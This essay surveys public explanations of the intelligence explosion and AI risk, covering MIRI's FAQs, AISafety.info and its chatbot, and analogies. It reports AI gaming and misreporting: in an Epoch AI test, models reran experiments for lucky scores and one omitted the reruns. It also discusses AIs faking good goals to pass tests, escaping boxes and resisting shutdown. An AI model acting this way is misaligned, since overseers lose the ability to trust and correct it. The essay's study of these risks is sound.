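# Explaining the intelligence explosion to the public: FAQs, videos and online outreach about AI risk

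## The intelligence explosion, and what it takes to explain it

The intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in machine ability that would begin once AI systems can design better AI systems. Each new system would be a better designer than the one before, and the process might end in superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. Since the early 2000s, a few organisations have tried to explain it to people with no background in computing, mainly because they think an intelligence explosion would carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of control over the future.

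The best known of the early explainers is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Other kinds of explainer came later. Research nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI test what AI systems can do and publish the results for both the public and specialists. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI want ordinary people to press their governments for limits on AI. Independent video makers, including Robert Miles and the animators of Rational Animations, explain the arguments on YouTube.

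### The argument as a chain

Set out for a stranger, the argument has six links:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different kinds of situation.
2. Machines can come to have more of that ability than humans have.
3. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that outdoes humans in general will outdo them at designing machines.
4. The machines it designs will be better designers in turn, so improvement may feed on itself and quickly run far past the human level.
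5. The goals of the resulting system may not be ours.
6. A system that pursues other goals, with far more ability than we have, could cause a catastrophe.

Good (1965) supplied the middle of the chain in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation just before that condition, although the page goes on to discuss control at length. Good was not an alarmist; he opens the paper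 by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and only later concedes that the human race might become redundant.

The definition in the first link comes from the AI researcher Shane Legg, and MIRI admits that it is a bit vague. It leaves out consciousness, so MIRI can accept the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block's arguments that certain kinds of machine cannot have a mind. MIRI's argument needs only machines that solve problems better than humans do. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose objected more directly that no computational machine can reproduce human thinking. MIRI answers that an AI need not be a classical computer. This reply is weak because the industry builds classical computers, and the growing list of tasks at which those computers beat people supports the claim better.

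In Good's version of the argument, a generally superior machine is by definition also a superior machine designer. This is as much a weakness as a strength, because real systems are uneven. One might write excellent code but be poor at choosing what to research, and whether such a system could cause an intelligence explosion would have to be checked, since it doesn't follow from the definition.

Most of the argument is over whether improvements lead to further improvements. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which requires that each improvement trigger an average, *k*, of more than one further improvement of similar size. If *k* is 0.8, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 improvements in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. A small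 difference in *k* thus separates a modest speed-up from an explosion, and Good's reasoning doesn't establish whether *k* is above or below one. A reader of the *FAI FAQ draft*, a trial answer that circulated for comment in 2011 ("FAI" stands for "Friendly AI"), raised this question, asking how anyone knows that making something more intelligent does not get exponentially harder. Another reader objected to the idea that machines would reach human level and then suddenly take off. This reader pointed out that computers have helped humans design computers for decades, and that a partnership in which the human share slowly shrinks gives a different growth curve.

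Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and is likely to come first. The chip production loop probably comes last because it requires building factories. Even if software improvements alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion, software and chip technology improvements together might, so evidence of a bottleneck in one loop does not rule out an explosion.

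A 2011 exchange comes close to the central disagreement about a machine's goals. When the first version of MIRI's page was posted for comment as *Singularity FAQ*, one critic objected to its talk of "predicting" those goals, arguing that you don't predict goals, you make them a certain way. Its author replied that in many AI designs nobody can explicitly set the goals. Readers who picture a programmer typing in a purpose will side with the critic and think that care can remove any danger, while those who picture a trained system, whose makers find out afterwards what it tends to do, will side with the author. MIRI adds the argument, known as instrumental convergence, that very different goals give a capable system the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, so even a dull purpose could bring the system into conflict with people.

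The step from an intelligence explosion to catastrophe depends on the idea that intelligence brings power. MIRI answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by saying that intelligence produced the gun. That is true, but it took a whole species many thousands of years. How much one AI system could do in a month, against people who already have guns, remains a matter of judgement.

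Because the links depend on one another, doubt accumulates. The physicist Michael Nielsen worked this through in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011). Let A be human-level AI within a hundred years, B the rapid and repeated self-improvement of those machines, and C a world transformed beyond recognition. Since C requires B, and B requires A,

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A).

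Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put p(A) and p(B|A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and p(C|B) from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying them gives a range from 0.2 per cent to just over 70 per cent, or roughly 1 to 50 per cent with more moderate inputs. He offers his ranges as guesses about what counts as overconfidence, but they show how two people who disagree only mildly about each step can reach very different conclusions. C is a transformation that could be good or bad, so estimating the probability of disaster means multiplying again by probabilities for goals and for harm. A reader who gives each of the five links after the definition an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion a probability of about 33 per cent.

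### Three meanings of "Singularity"

For years people usually called all this "the Singularity", which caused problems of its own. Yudkowsky found that the name covered three separate ideas, each with a modest core and a strong form.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong form | Chief advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other, up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |
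| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make a future stranger than science fiction | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vernor Vinge |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil |

The core claims support each other, but their strong forms contradict each other, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Anyone who extends today's curve of computer progress to 2099 is predicting a world that is unpredictable according to the event-horizon view, and is assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break.

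A newcomer who is taught the three ideas as one has no way to notice this. In the 2011 discussion of the *Singularity FAQ*, a reader complained that the page defined "Singularity" as the intelligence explosion but then answered the question of when it would happen with forecasts of other things. The reader wrote that Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 bore little resemblance to what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. The author agreed and made a change. MIRI's later version still lists forecasts for human-level machines, superintelligence, the explosion itself, and a merging of human and artificial intelligence. Each entry names its event, but a reader skimming for dates will think the experts disagree about when one event will happen, when their dates differ partly because they refer to different events.

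The physics analogy behind the word "singularity" also misleads anyone who takes it seriously. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out that physics works perfectly well at a black hole's event horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity inside. Yudkowsky eventually told visitors to his website that the word had picked up "unsavory connotations" and that they should forget it. MIRI's page now has "Intelligence Explosion" in its title.

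### Where the idea stands in late 2026

In 2011, people explaining the intelligence explosion had to ask readers to imagine machines that help build better machines. Such machines now exist, though it is still unclear how much they help.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because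 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the insiders' name for the loop.) He puts the pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional timeline of an intelligence explosion.

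Whether a doubled pace becomes an explosion depends on whether the acceleration compounds, which is the old dispute about *k*. If it does compound, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Output figures do not settle the dispute. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR warns that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He still estimates from his own modelling that a researcher's effective output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues reject that conclusion.

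A test by Epoch AI offers evidence that AI research cannot so far be fully automated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were each given 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. Their results were compared with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's produced no gain. Both models also reran near-identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short, which suggests that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as having one. The test covered only one task and one comparison method, and Owen and Bye stress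 that scores are rising fast.

METR's own tests suggest the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes giving models some tasks that call for judgement, including designing new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

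An explainer can now cite measurements to support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but that AI can do the research alone, or that the speed-up will compound, still has to be inferred. This distinction is easily lost, as in the summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which gives the twofold figure without the restriction to well-defined tasks.

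### The missing step

Explanations of this argument often fail because they skip a premise that the reader does not have. The explainer takes that premise for granted and so cannot see that it is missing.

In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. I. J. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he stressed that Bowden, though intelligent, had overlooked that for perhaps double the cost the same machine could be ultraintelligent, and could then design other machines.

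The *Singularity FAQ* described a computer copy of a human brain running a million times faster than the original. One reader warned that this lay "a few inferential leaps" beyond many people, who have no idea that electronic circuits are much faster than nerve cells. The author replied that surely everyone knows a calculator beats them at arithmetic. The reader agreed, but said it is a leap from there to a machine that runs the equivalent of neurons faster than a person does, and that some very smart people had been surprised to hear it. The author then added an eight-word parenthesis. A third commenter doubted the calculator comparison itself, suggesting that brains may just be badly arranged for arithmetic. A missing step can take only a few words to fix, but finding this one took a reader who was willing to say where others would get lost.

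An explanation can lose readers by leaving an objection unanswered as well as by skipping a step. The person who asked whether intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve had followed the argument and wanted an answer. Another commenter on the same draft thought counterarguments didn't belong in a page of definitions. That may be right, but a reader who shares the first commenter's doubt and finds no reply will stop at the same step as a reader who never understood it, and from the outside the two look alike.

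### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Telling such readers apart requires a separate word, and a separate measurement, for each thing an explanation might achieve:

- **Exposure:** the person has met the message. Views and copies sold measure this.
- **Comprehension:** the person can restate the idea and apply it to a new case.
- **Belief:** the person thinks it true, or gives it some stated probability.
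- **Concern:** the person worries about it, or ranks it among the problems that matter.
- **Action:** the person does something, such as giving money or writing to a legislator.

People can watch a video about AI risk without understanding it. Someone might play a clip about AI ending the world while cooking, then say the next day that some computer people think robots will turn evil. The clip's view count would still go up by one. In 2007, Yudkowsky called this result "Apocalyptism", the version of the Singularity that people pick up third-hand, in which some nerds expect some huge, unspecified nerd thing to happen.

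A month later she reads a long explainer. She can then explain the chain in her own words, and when a friend describes an AI told to shorten hospital waiting lists, she works out for herself that it might do so by keeping patients off them. But she thinks research gets harder faster than machines get better, so she does not believe the conclusion. After the news from Anthropic, she changes her mind and puts the chance of disaster at one in ten. This does not trouble her. She thinks of it as she thinks of asteroid strikes, and she is more worried about her mother's hip operation on Thursday.

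She becomes concerned only when her son chooses a computing degree and she starts to wonder what he will graduate into. She lies awake over it, but she signs nothing and writes to nobody, because she can't think what a bookkeeper in a plumbing firm is supposed to do about superintelligence. Yet she might have signed a petition if a campaigner had asked her the morning after the clip, when she still thought it was about evil robots.

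## Written and interactive FAQs

A page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) suits a subject that draws the same objections year after year, because someone with a single doubt can go straight to the answer. An essayist can assume that anyone reading the fifth paragraph has read the first four. But search engines, forum links and friends send people to the middle of an FAQ, so the author has to write each answer to make sense by itself.

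Repeating earlier material in each answer adds a lot of text when every step of the argument depends on the ones before it. Written straight through, the six steps from a definition of intelligence to a possible catastrophe take six passages. If every step had its own answer, and every answer restated the steps before it, the author would have to write 21 passages (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6). Most authors repeat a little and link to other answers for the rest, which helps only readers who notice that they are missing something and are willing to click.

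### The Singularity Institute's FAQ

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the *Singularity FAQ* for the Singularity Institute in 2011, and MIRI still hosts a 2013 version as the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Its 22 questions fall into four parts: one question on basics, nine on how likely an intelligence explosion is, three on its consequences, and nine on "Friendly AI", then the name for AI that would stay safe and good for people after an intelligence explosion.

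The basics are Good's definition and a list of machine successes. A program written in 1956 proved mathematical theorems, one of them more elegantly than Russell and Whitehead had. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Watson won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and a robot called Adam formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. The list makes a machine that designs AI seem like a natural next step, but each machine on it did only one job, and none designed AI.

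Much of the part on likelihood describes ways an intelligence explosion might come about. Besides programming a general intelligence, Muehlhauser considers copying a human brain into a computer, altering genes (researchers had improved the memory of mice by boosting one gene), and connecting brains to machines. He includes genes and implants because smarter humans might bring on an intelligence explosion sooner. But readers have to go through all this before they learn how likely the event is, and one reviewer found the placement odd. The part ends with reasons the explosion might never happen, such as an unforeseen obstacle, a nuclear war, or a lasting world dictatorship that holds back the technology.

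In his section on consequences, Muehlhauser lists cures, peace and longer lives as possible benefits, along with three ways things could go wrong. A weak AI with bad goals would do best to fake good ones until it was strong, so tests might not expose it. Competition between companies or armies might push designers to run AIs whose goals they know are wrong and rely on other controls. A harmless-sounding goal might also have unforeseen results. For example, a machine told to maximise human happiness might find it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

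The part on Friendly AI responds to solutions that newcomers tend to propose. One is to keep the machine in a box with no internet access. Muehlhauser answers that its owners would be tempted to let it out because it would do its job better with more resources, that it might talk its way out, and that other laboratories would soon build more such machines. Another proposal is to forbid it to do harm. He argues that a superintelligence would be clever enough to remove a ban added from outside, and that a ban written into its goals would need a definition of harm. If harm means pain, the machine could rewire people to feel none. He compares listing every forbidden act to writing a cake recipe that begins "Don't use avocados. Don't use a toaster."

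Some researchers had proposed teaching the machine morality from thousands of cases that people had judged. Muehlhauser replies that people disagree about the cases, and that the machine may draw the wrong lesson from them. He describes a program trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days, so the program learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. The most ambitious proposal is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a first AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and gives those wishes to the superintelligence. This would avoid locking in the morals of the day, which would have been a mistake in ancient Greece. Some critics doubt that humanity's wishes would ever converge.

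This part suits the FAQ format best because the proposals don't build on one another. A reader who has just thought of keeping an AI in a box can go straight to that answer without reading the others.

### What the reviewers changed

Muehlhauser announced the page on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI, and revised it in response to criticism. The most thorough critic worked backwards from the end and objected to a sentence that began "We have already seen", because "a FAQ can be entered at any question". Muehlhauser had nothing to link to, so he cut the sentence. The same critic complained that a phrase about humanity's complex wants appeared about five times. Muehlhauser defended the repetition because not everybody will read an FAQ from start to finish. Both complaints are fair, but they conflict, because the repetition that annoys someone reading straight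 through lets someone else start at question 4.5. MIRI's page still mentions people in jars four times, across two answers.

Question 4.5 asks whether one could program a superintelligence to maximise human pleasure. The review left its answer like this:

| Version posted for review | Present version | Critic's objection |
|---|---|---|
| An AI told to minimise suffering "would simply kill all humans" | It "might simply kill all humans" | Too certain |
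| Rewiring or replacing people "would be easier" than running a utopia | It "might be easier" | Nobody knows what is easy for so foreign a mind |
| No decision theory can "predict" the decisions of a self-modifying agent | No decision theory can "process" them | People decide such things; they don't predict them |
| "Nozick's experience machines" | Unchanged | Opaque to a newcomer |
| "Utilitarian" designs | Unchanged | A new term with no introduction |

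Changing "would" to "might" did not weaken the argument. The answer concludes only that designing a superintelligence to do what we want is harder than it first looks, which follows if an innocent instruction could end in disaster. Changing "predict" to "process" addressed the critic's point but left a sentence that few newcomers could paraphrase. Muehlhauser said that the link was there for people who didn't know the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like. With a one-clause explanation in the text, those readers wouldn't have needed to follow the link.

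In the best-known correction, Muehlhauser filled in a missing step about speed by adding eight words to say that computer circuits communicate much faster than neurons. The reader who prompted the change had also asked him to explain that brains still beat computers at so many tasks because fifty years of programming had not caught up with several hundred million years of evolution. He left that out, so someone who accepts that circuits are faster may well wonder why computers aren't already cleverer than us.

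According to the next sentence on the page, a copied brain running at a million times normal speed would do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. At that speed, one second would equal a million seconds of normal thinking, or about eleven and a half days. Thirty-one years is about a billion seconds, so the figure is about a thousand times too high. Nobody in the review thread mentions the error.

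One objection Muehlhauser never settled. If harm means thwarting people's desires, he wrote, the machine could rewire the desires. A commenter replied that people also desire to keep the desires they have, so a machine forbidden to thwart desires could not rewire them. Muehlhauser rewrote the answer but kept the sentence, and another reader stepped in to ask whose desires the machine would consult:

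- If it consults the people who exist after it has acted, it can make them easy to please, and by then nobody minds.
- If it uses a snapshot taken when someone switches it on, nobody may ever change their mind.
- If it keeps updating the snapshot, the machine has a reason to stop the updates, because a later version with different aims would make a world that scores worse by its present ones.

The commenter objected that a snapshot would include the wish to be free to change one's mind. The reply was that the machine might then steer people's minds by ordinary persuasion. This is a good argument, but a newcomer who shares the commenter's doubt won't find it on the page, where the discussion ends with the sentence about rewiring desires and "And so on."

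### A landing page and its picture

Muehlhauser also set up *IntelligenceExplosion.com*, a short primer with a bibliography. He modelled it on the pages that the philosopher Nick Bostrom kept for the simulation argument and other topics. Commenters found jargon here too. One suggested replacing our "light cone" (the part of the universe that anything setting out from here could ever reach) with "our part of the universe".

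Most of the discussion was about the picture. The first one was an animation of an arrow running from one brain to another. A commenter who already understood the idea took a while to see what it meant, and another would have preferred no picture. Someone proposed thought bubbles in which people imagine an artificial brain, the brain appears, and it then imagines a bigger one. Someone else suggested a brain in the shape of a mushroom cloud, which might have come across as "mind blowing".

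Muehlhauser replaced the animation with an image that compared the intelligence of an AI with that of people. One commenter thought the image was much better. In his experience, people easily grasp the process, even when it is explained poorly, but struggle to grasp the result, a machine with intelligence beyond the human range. Another thought newcomers would think the image was exaggerated unless they first saw the scale of intelligence as people normally imagine it.

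### What has aged

Muehlhauser's most outdated statement is that computers "remain far short of human intelligence." In 2026, MIRI reported on its news page that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry by itself.

Muehlhauser's account of how people would build such machines has not held up well either. He lists three ways to program a general intelligence: combine dozens of separate components, using neural networks or simulated evolution; start from a formal model of perfect intelligence and approximate it; or write a "seed AI" that improves itself. Companies instead trained single, very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a critic made the broader charge that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a seed AI, mocked the neural-network approach and played down the importance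 of computing power. This criticism applies less to Muehlhauser's page. He warns in question 4.8 that an AI made from neural networks or reinforcement learning would have no "slot" to put a goal in and would end up with a goal that was hard to predict, which describes the present difficulty well.

His claim about what he called "literalness" has held up less well. He wrote that a superintelligence would act only on precise specifications, and that nobody had stated "maximize human happiness" rigorously enough for programmers to use. People now give AI systems loosely worded requests in plain English, and the systems mostly understand what they mean. The narrower point still holds that a system pursues whatever its construction makes it pursue, which can differ from what its makers wanted even if it understands perfectly what they wanted.

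People disagree about how much the change in technology matters to the argument. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one commenter quoted a review by Clara Collier, who complained that AI methods had changed completely while MIRI's story had not, and argued that systems trained on human writing take in human values. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered that the type of system had never been crucial. He argued that anything capable enough to do what people want from it would be very hard to make safe, and that systems that are grown instead of built are harder still. If he is right, an explainer could drop Muehlhauser's list of routes without weakening the argument, which would rest on whether people can pin down a capable system's goals.

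Muehlhauser's answer about boxes assumed that an AI's owners would be cautious. As Sabien pointed out in the same discussion, companies now let their systems talk to anyone on Earth and often let them write and run their own code. Temptation, the first of Muehlhauser's three reasons, was enough to make them do this. Other details are outdated. He wrote that Congress wanted a third of American ground systems to be robotic by 2025, but soldiers still drive most of them. His list of people working on the problem names two institutes and a handful of individuals, and one of the institutes, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

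MIRI already had a newer FAQ, which Rob Bensinger wrote in 2016, with seven questions instead of 22. He wrote of "aligning" AI with human interests where Muehlhauser had written of making it friendly. He also replaced the mixed forecasts with one survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 of whom answered. Their median estimates gave a 10 per cent chance by 2023, and a 50 per cent chance by 2048, of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. These estimates all concern the same event, which removes the confusion that readers had complained of in 2011. But Bensinger's long answers on research problems, with terms such as "ontology identification", suit prospective donors or mathematicians better than newcomers.

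### AISafety.info

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started a larger FAQ that many people could write together, first called Stampy and now AISafety.info. The team wrote in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) that most FAQs are either "too long so you can't find your question" or "too short so it doesn't answer your question". Their site opens with a few sample questions. Clicking on one shows its answer and related questions, and readers can find others through a search that matches meaning as well as wording.

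Some questions come from readers, who can send the editors any question the search fails to match, and others come from public discussion threads. The editors keep a list of questions that need work. A writer takes one, drafts an answer in a shared document, asks for comments on Miles's Discord chat server, and requests a reviewer when the draft is ready. The writer also lists related questions in the document, which the site offers as follow-ups.

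Volunteers did all this work at first. In 2023 the team began paying "distillation fellows" $2,500 a month for three months of full-time writing and editing. It offered up to five places in the first round and at least five in the second. It chose fellows mainly by the quality of their trial answers and how much they helped other applicants. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, recruited for the second round with a three-day writing contest that June. In *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* he offered prizes of $100 to $1,000 for the four best entries and $200 for one serious entry picked at random.

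At its soft launch in October 2023 the site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. A funding bid from the same year, Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, lists about $100,000 in grants for the fellowships. That is about $360 per live answer, although the money also paid for drafts and revisions, and volunteers wrote some of the answers.

After the launch, a reader with no expertise in AI, the kind the site was meant for, went through the introduction sentence by sentence. The reader asked which AI systems were growing more capable, what they were capable of, and how a system could attain superhuman skill. After two rounds of paid editing, the introduction still left out the same kind of step as the one about circuits and neurons twelve years earlier. The team replied that a short overview has to leave gaps, but that this one had room for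 more text and links. Another visitor found that opened answers piled up on the screen, with no way to tell which question had led to which.

AISafety.info has since added two introductions to read from start to finish. *Intro to AI safety* builds the case in short linked articles, and *A case for AI safety* presents it as one continuous piece. This is sensible because an FAQ works for people who already have a question, and someone new to the argument doesn't know what to ask.

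The site's interface makes it hard to see the full range of questions it covers. An admirer with no connection to the project found the interface "optimized for beginners" and compiled *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, which sorts the questions into branches. Several would have been familiar to Muehlhauser, such as why we can't put the AI in a box. Others cover religious belief, the idea that companies are a similar danger, and careers in the field. The site was still growing in February 2026, when it published an article on representation theorems, an advanced topic in the mathematics of preference.

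AISafety.info had about 20,000 unique visitors a month in mid-2023. Kaas reported 15,000 for a 30-day period around the soft launch, but warned on Manifund that this was a poor guide to longer-term traffic because the team had hardly promoted the site. Both numbers measure exposure. When someone asked how many visitors went on to want to get involved, the reply gave only another visitor count. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team reports that it has halved its spending to $6,000 a month and is down to a skeleton crew. The appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it sought.

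### The chatbot

Human editors can cover common questions but not the endless uncommon ones, so the team built a chatbot, also called Stampy. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. If the site has a human-written answer to the question, the chatbot shows it.
2. If not, the program searches a curated library of articles, papers and blog posts. The team has cut these into short passages and stored each one as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The program turns the question into numbers too and picks the nearest passages.
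3. It hands those passages to a language model, with instructions to write an answer from them and cite them.
4. The reader sees the answer, with links to the sources.

In principle, a chatbot avoids an old problem with FAQs, because a reader who is lost can say so and get the missing step immediately. The slides for *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) list this kind of back-and-forth among the design aims, along with less jargon, language suited to the reader's level, and no invented facts. They also mention a LessWrong user's $5,000 bounty for a chatbot that could take people quickly through the standard bad arguments about alignment, and link to four rival prototypes.

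AISafety.info admits that the chatbot sometimes makes things up, and tells readers to check the sources when in doubt. That is good advice for a researcher, but a newcomer who can't judge a two-paragraph summary will struggle with the technical paper behind it. The chatbot's answers also depend on what is in its library. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* promises to represent all the major positions among AI safety researchers, but people who think the whole field is mistaken are less likely to have written for the library, so the chatbot will tend to answer a sceptic's question with the views of people who disagree with the sceptic.

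The most direct evidence of how people use the chatbot is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, notes by a team member who watched two months of screen recordings from the summer of 2024. Many visitors scrolled a little and left. Some clicked on a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer continued to another question, and they nearly always chose one that the site suggested. Only a few outsiders typed sincere questions of their own. One in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI so keen to achieve its objective wouldn't just change the objective. A game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice on moving into AI safety.

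Someone who asked whether AI would kill everyone got an error message. Someone else asked why people assume that future AI will be much smarter than humans, which is the second link of the chain, and had no reply after several minutes. A visitor who typed "What is instrumental convergence?" received machine-written text although the site had a human-written answer, so the first step of the procedure had failed. At times the chatbot referred to "the sources provided" when it had none, which the team member traced to the way the program summarised the conversation. In the notes, the team called the replies to the outsiders' questions satisfactory, but this is its own opinion, and recordings of mouse movements can't show whether visitors understood what was on the page.

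### Asking people

The team also ran monthly threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good, where anyone could ask a beginner's question about AI safety. People didn't have to look for an answer before asking, and shy people could send questions through an anonymous form. Readers were asked to think very carefully before downvoting a question. The organisers encouraged fairly long answers that would also help people with similar questions, and planned to reuse the material on AISafety.info.

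These threads bring up questions that an expert would be unlikely to think of. One person could read a pessimistic article and conclude that everyone was going to die, then read an optimistic one and feel reassured, and wanted to know exactly where the two sides disagree. Another asked whether the concerns make sense only to atheists who think the mind is a kind of computation. When somebody asked which concepts the questioner meant, it emerged that a person who believes in life after death may see extinction differently, and that some Christians believe in prophecies that rule it out. A search box would not have asked that follow-up question. But the thread drew only eleven comments, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum are not the general public.

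### The questions behind the book

MIRI took the written FAQ furthest in 2025. When Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's communications team compiled an online supplement with a page of questions for each chapter. The team expected it to run to between 150,000 and 300,000 words, far more than most books. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that they needn't read the whole supplement and invite them to submit any question it lacks.

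The supplement breaks the rule that each answer should stand alone. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* omits the questions that the chapter itself covers, including what intelligence is and whether machines can become smarter than humans. Those are the first two steps in the argument, so a visitor without the book starts at the third. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* begins by referring to a list in Chapter 1. This avoids repetition for people who own the book, but visitors who arrive from a search engine may not have it.

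The book's title also raises the old question of "would" versus "might". In 2011 Muehlhauser softened "would" to "might" in the text itself. The book's title is stated as a certainty, and the qualification appears separately in MIRI's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Someone who shouts this isn't ruling out a miracle cure. People do talk like this, but someone who sees only the cover won't see the explanation.

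The supplement gives beginners' questions serious answers. MIRI's *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* starts with the chatbots readers know and then turns to the smarter-than-human systems that the leading companies say they want to build. One blogger, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the online material for Chapter 13 was more direct than the book itself. Lawfare's reviewer noted the "extensive online resources to address objections" but still found the central thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

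Muehlhauser's eight words about circuits and neurons have meanwhile grown into a footnote of more than 500. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. MIRI allows a thousand transistor operations, one after another, for each firing. With a billion switchings a second, this gives

1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000,

so a machine could in principle think 10,000 times faster than a person. The footnote stresses that this is no estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would take. Critics called the comparison a serious error all the same, on the grounds that a neuron does far more work than a transistor and that clock speed is a poor guide to speed of thought. Defenders replied that the sum concerns only steps that must happen in sequence, since a machine can share out the rest among more chips. One critic accepted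 this and withdrew the objection, while another still thought a thousand operations far too few. A reader who only needed to hear that circuits are faster than neurons was better off with the eight words.

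## Analogies, stories and real incidents

Explainers usually compare AI with something their readers know when they describe an experience nobody has had, such as living alongside something far cleverer than people. They can state simpler points in a few words, such as that circuits are faster than neurons.

An argument by analogy starts from a conclusion people accept about a familiar case, then claims that AI resembles that case in the way that matters. Someone might argue that governments regulate cigarettes because cigarettes can do more harm than good, and should regulate AI for the same reason. A critic can deny that governments should regulate cigarettes, or point out that cigarettes are addictive and AI perhaps is not. The defender then has to name the property that justifies regulation in both cases, such as a risk that people can't meaningfully consent to. Once she has named it,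 she could argue from it directly, without mentioning cigarettes. So an analogy helps most when nobody has worked out the direct argument, or when the listener would struggle to follow it. But listeners don't know which resemblances the speaker had in mind, and may pick up others.

### The child who inherits a company

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, asks readers to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a company worth $1 trillion, with no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire someone to run the company, look after the money and make the decisions a parent would, such as choosing a school. The child has no CVs or references and must judge candidates by whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can devise.

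So much money attracts all sorts of applicants. "Saints" want to look after the child's long-term interests. "Sycophants" will do whatever pleases the child now, and "schemers" want the fortune for purposes of their own. The child might try several tests:

- **Ask for their plans.** An eight-year-old can't tell a good five-year plan from one that merely sounds good.
- **Pick whoever decides as the child would.** A sycophant will then run a trillion-dollar company the way an eight-year-old would run it, and a schemer will pretend to until the job is safe.
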